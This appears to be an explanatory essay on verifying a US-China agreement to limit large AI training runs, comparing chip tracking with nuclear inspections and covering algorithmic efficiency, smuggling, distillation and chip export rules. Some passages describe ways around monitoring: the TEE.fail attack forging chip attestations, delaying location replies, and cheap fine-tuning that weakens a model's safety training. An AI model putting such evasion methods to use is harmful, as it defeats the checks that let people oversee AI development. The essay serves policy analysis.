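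### Three inspections a year or seven

In the 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban, the United States wanted to inspect the sites of seven suspicious tremors a year, and the Soviet Union would accept only three. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist. Each inspection was also a chance to spy. Suppose there were 100 ambiguous tremors in a year and one was a secret test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 3 per cent chance of finding it with three visits and a 7 per cent chance with seven. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but no one could calculate whether their chances were good enough.

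Daley applies this to an imaginary agreement in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain amount of compute before it starts. A joint secretariat would compare records from the chips with a list of who owns them, and could ask to visit if something looked wrong. Each country would get warning of what the other was doing, but the agreement would not limit the training either could do.

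Even this could be hard to sustain, because solving one problem can worsen another. More detailed records would make cheating harder but reveal more about how a company trains its models. If negotiators removed those details, they would leave more uncertainty, which domestic opponents could use to demand more intrusive checks. Better AI for analysing the records would help inspectors find violations, but also help them infer secrets. A government that expected its lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to give any warning.

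Nuclear negotiators found ways to protect secrets during inspections. Under New START, the host country put soft covers over the warheads on a missile so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Under earlier treaties, American and Soviet inspectors lived outside each other's missile factories in teams of about 30. They were not allowed into the factories but could X-ray large containers that came out.

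### Putting chips in the place of fissile material

Baker works out how inspectors could use similar methods to track advanced AI chips. Baker offers the proposal as an illustration of what is possible and does not recommend it as a policy.

| Step | Nuclear material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The government lists its sites and their designs | The government lists data centres, chip factories and the machines that make chips |
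| Accounting | Sites record the amount of material coming in and going out | Owners record each chip's identity number and location |
| Seals and cameras | They show whether anyone has moved the material | They show whether anyone has moved a chip or tampered with it |
| Inspection | Inspectors count, weigh and sample | Inspectors choose identity numbers at random and ask to see those chips |
| Search for secret sites | Intelligence tips, satellite images and traces of uranium | Intelligence tips, satellite images and purchases of equipment |
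| Report | The IAEA reports to its board and, if necessary, the Security Council | A new agency would need someone to report to |

The lack of an agency is a serious obstacle for now. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examined 24 IAEA tools and looked for an AI version of each. Krawec rated a full inventory of data-centre hardware as hard to achieve in the near future, because some authority would need the power to demand it. A public database of news reports, research papers and shipping records would be much easier, since researchers could build it without anyone's permission.

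Inspectors would also have to check what AI chips have been calculating, not only where they are, because the same chip can train a model for a hospital or an army. Nuclear inspectors hardly need this step, since they can learn most of what matters about a can of plutonium by weighing and testing it. For this check, Baker relies on a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, in which chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights they were working on. The developer would keep a record of the training, and inspectors would re-run small parts of the training to see whether the results matched.

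### Supply and detection

Chips are easier to control than uranium at the point of production. Kahn and Horowitz note in AI Frontiers that Nvidia dominates the design of advanced chips, and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Uranium mines and nuclear facilities are much more spread out. Kahn and Horowitz expect China to catch up eventually, so the advantage may be temporary.

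Use of the chips is concentrated too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in AI clusters and China about 15 per cent. An agreement between the two could therefore cover roughly nine-tenths of that computing power.

But chips can be smuggled. Gomes describes a network that used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At roughly $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips. Baker assumes that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, so this one network smuggled about half the lower figure.

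At close range, hidden nuclear work is easier to detect than hidden AI work, because centrifuges scatter tiny particles of uranium that inspectors can pick up on a cloth, while chips leave no such trace. A very large data centre is hard to hide, since 100,000 advanced chips need well over 100 megawatts of electricity, but 1,000 chips need only a little over one megawatt and could sit in an ordinary-looking factory. Inspectors could probably find the largest secret projects but would miss many small ones. Whether that matters depends on how much a small project can do, which changes every year.

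### How quickly a limit goes out of date

Plutonium-239 decays so slowly that a kilogram loses only about 29 milligrams a year, but AI developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) measured this using more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

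Suppose governments had set a limit of 10²⁵ calculations, the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk, because a model trained with that much compute could do something dangerous. At the rate that Ho and colleagues measured, the two materials would compare like this:

| Years after setting the limit | Calculations needed for the same ability | What remains of 8 kg of plutonium-239 |
|---|---|---|
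| 0 | 10²⁵ | 8 kg |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 7.9998 kg |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.9995 kg |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 7.9991 kg |

After two years, a developer could build the dangerous model with an eighth of the permitted compute. The harshest critics of the IAEA think its significant quantities are also eight times too high, but that argument has gone on for decades and the amounts of material have stayed the same.

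Hardware also gets about 30 per cent cheaper each year, according to figures that Gomes cites. Together, the two trends would cut the cost of training the same model by about three quarters each year. A model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $1.5 million three years later.

Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, mostly before 2023, so the rate for today's dangerous abilities could be quite different. The price of using a finished model has fallen even faster. Gomes reports a 280-fold drop between November 2022 and October 2024 for a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. We can infer little about training from that figure, but it means many more people can afford to run a model once it exists.

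Falling compute requirements also make inspections harder. If a forbidden project needs only an eighth as many chips, inspectors have to check about eight times as many to have the same chance of finding one the project used. The IAEA has found it difficult even to discuss halving one of its threshold quantities for nuclear material, while an AI agency might have to halve its compute threshold every eight months.

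In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose that experts regularly lower the compute limit as models reach a known level of ability with less compute. They note that the European Commission can already update the EU's threshold without a full vote of Parliament. The United States and China would have no such authority above them, so they would need to agree on a formula in advance or negotiate every change. Lowering the limit is less necessary if the aim is only to monitor the most advanced models of the day, because their developers usually use far more compute than before.

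### Baker's case that the problem is manageable

Baker is cautiously optimistic about verifying limits on very large training runs. For each of the main objections that governments are likely to raise, Baker looks for a nuclear agreement that overcame something at least as difficult.

The most obvious objection to verifying limits on AI is that governments may not want to reveal where their data centres are. But the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, and nearly all countries tell the IAEA where their nuclear power stations are.

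Baker thinks the cost of inspections would be acceptable too. In the early 2020s there were perhaps 100 to 1,000 large data centres worldwide, while the IAEA was making about 2,900 inspections a year on a verification budget of roughly $150 million. Assuming a very high total of 2.5 billion chips, Baker estimates that inspectors would need to check 580,000 a year to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a violation that used 10,000 chips, or 58,000 a year for one that used 100,000. By comparison, the IAEA checks roughly 165,000 seals and other items. If there were only 20 million relevant chips, about 4,600 checks would give the same chance of detecting a 10,000-chip violation.

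Governments might also refuse inspections because nobody has inspected AI before. Baker replies that nuclear inspections began with small research reactors and expanded over decades, and that the superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. A weak early system for AI could likewise make a stronger one easier to accept.

The optimism depends on somebody developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and on governments setting up a first system that they can quickly strengthen. The history Baker describes is good evidence for the second idea but little help with the first, because, as Baker acknowledges, nuclear inspectors never had to work out what a computer had been doing.

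### Tests of chip-based checks

Computer scientists have made some progress on verifying limits on AI without exposing secrets. Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that could let one country run an agreed program on its secret data and prove to another country that the result was genuine, without revealing the data. In principle, China could confirm that an American training run had stayed below a limit without learning how the model worked.

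In *DiFR*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) tested a way to check whether a data centre is doing the work its operator claims. An inspector takes a sample of a model's answers and re-runs the same questions on a trusted computer. The answers may not match exactly, because tiny rounding differences between computers can change a word. Even so, the method could tell a model from a compressed version of itself almost perfectly after about 300 tokens, the word fragments that models produce. This would help show that a data centre was serving customers and not secretly training a new model, but it would not reveal work that the operator left out of the records.

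Chips could also help to verify their own location. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software for this that customers could choose to install. It partly relies on how long a chip takes to reply to a distant server. A smuggler could lengthen that time by delaying the reply, but not reduce it below the signal's travel time. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds has to come from within about 1,000 kilometres.

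All such checks fail if someone can forge a chip's replies. In October 2025 American researchers published an attack called TEE.fail on the protected modes of Intel and AMD server processors. They put a device costing less than $1,000 between a processor and its memory and extracted the secret keys that the processor uses to certify its software. The keys let them pass off unprotected AI work as protected, including work on Nvidia chips.

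The attack requires physical access to the server, which keeps most criminals out. In an arms agreement, however, the government under inspection would own the server and could take as long as it liked. A record kept by the chip is therefore not enough, and inspectors would probably still need seals and cameras around the machines. These tests suggest that inspectors could check honest records with few resources, but they do not yet show that chips can resist a government determined to cheat.

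### Copied weights and distillation

Even a perfect count of chips would not cover models that already exist. By 2025 the website Hugging Face had more than two million public models, and people can run many of them on an ordinary computer. Some changes to a model also take too little compute for any compute limit to catch. Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues (2024) in which ten training examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, were enough to weaken a model's safety training.

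Developers can also get around a limit through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a strong model's answers to a large number of questions. The weaker model can gain much of the strong model's ability with far less compute than the strong model needed, and without anyone stealing weights. Inspectors could therefore find every chip where it should be, doing only permitted work, and still miss the distillation.

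In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). How much the companies gained is uncertain. An American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people who knew the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and fissile material can't be copied in any similar way.

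Both objections are very damaging to a plan like the NPT, in which a few countries have advanced AI and try to keep everyone else from getting it. They are much less damaging to a joint limit on the most advanced models, because a developer can only copy or distil a model that somebody has already trained. If no one trains a more dangerous model, there is none to copy. People could still misuse the models that exist when the limit begins.

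Gomes concludes instead that restricting open models may push people towards smuggled chips and unmonitored services. Gomes would allow wide access to model weights but build checks into the hardware that runs them. This approach would work better in new data centres than on computers people already own.

### The November 2026 chip rule and "Pacing the Frontier"

The United States already controls chips on its own, without an agreement that would need verifying. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries instead of importing them.

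A register of chip locations would not show who is using the chips. A rented chip can be where its owner says it is while a company in another country uses it to train a model. Uranium has to be at the plant that enriches it, but a customer can use a chip from anywhere. An AI inspectorate would therefore need records of customers as well as chips, though customers can hide their identities by renting through other companies.

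Access to chips still appears to matter a great deal. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all its overseas computing power. If that is right, more efficient methods and distillation have not yet made large amounts of compute unnecessary.

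Some employees of AI companies want governments to prepare for an agreement. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of them published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter is evidence that many people close to the technology think such tools are worth building, but not that the tools would work.

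Automated research may be harder to verify than a single large training run. It could consist of many small experiments, each below any limit on compute, run in a data centre that also serves customers. Inspectors would need to understand what the experiments were for, but by counting chips they could learn only how many could run at once.

The United States and China could test these methods before agreeing to any limits. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each country's test site to compare their instruments. Two years later, both governments ratified a treaty they had signed in 1974 to limit the size of underground tests.
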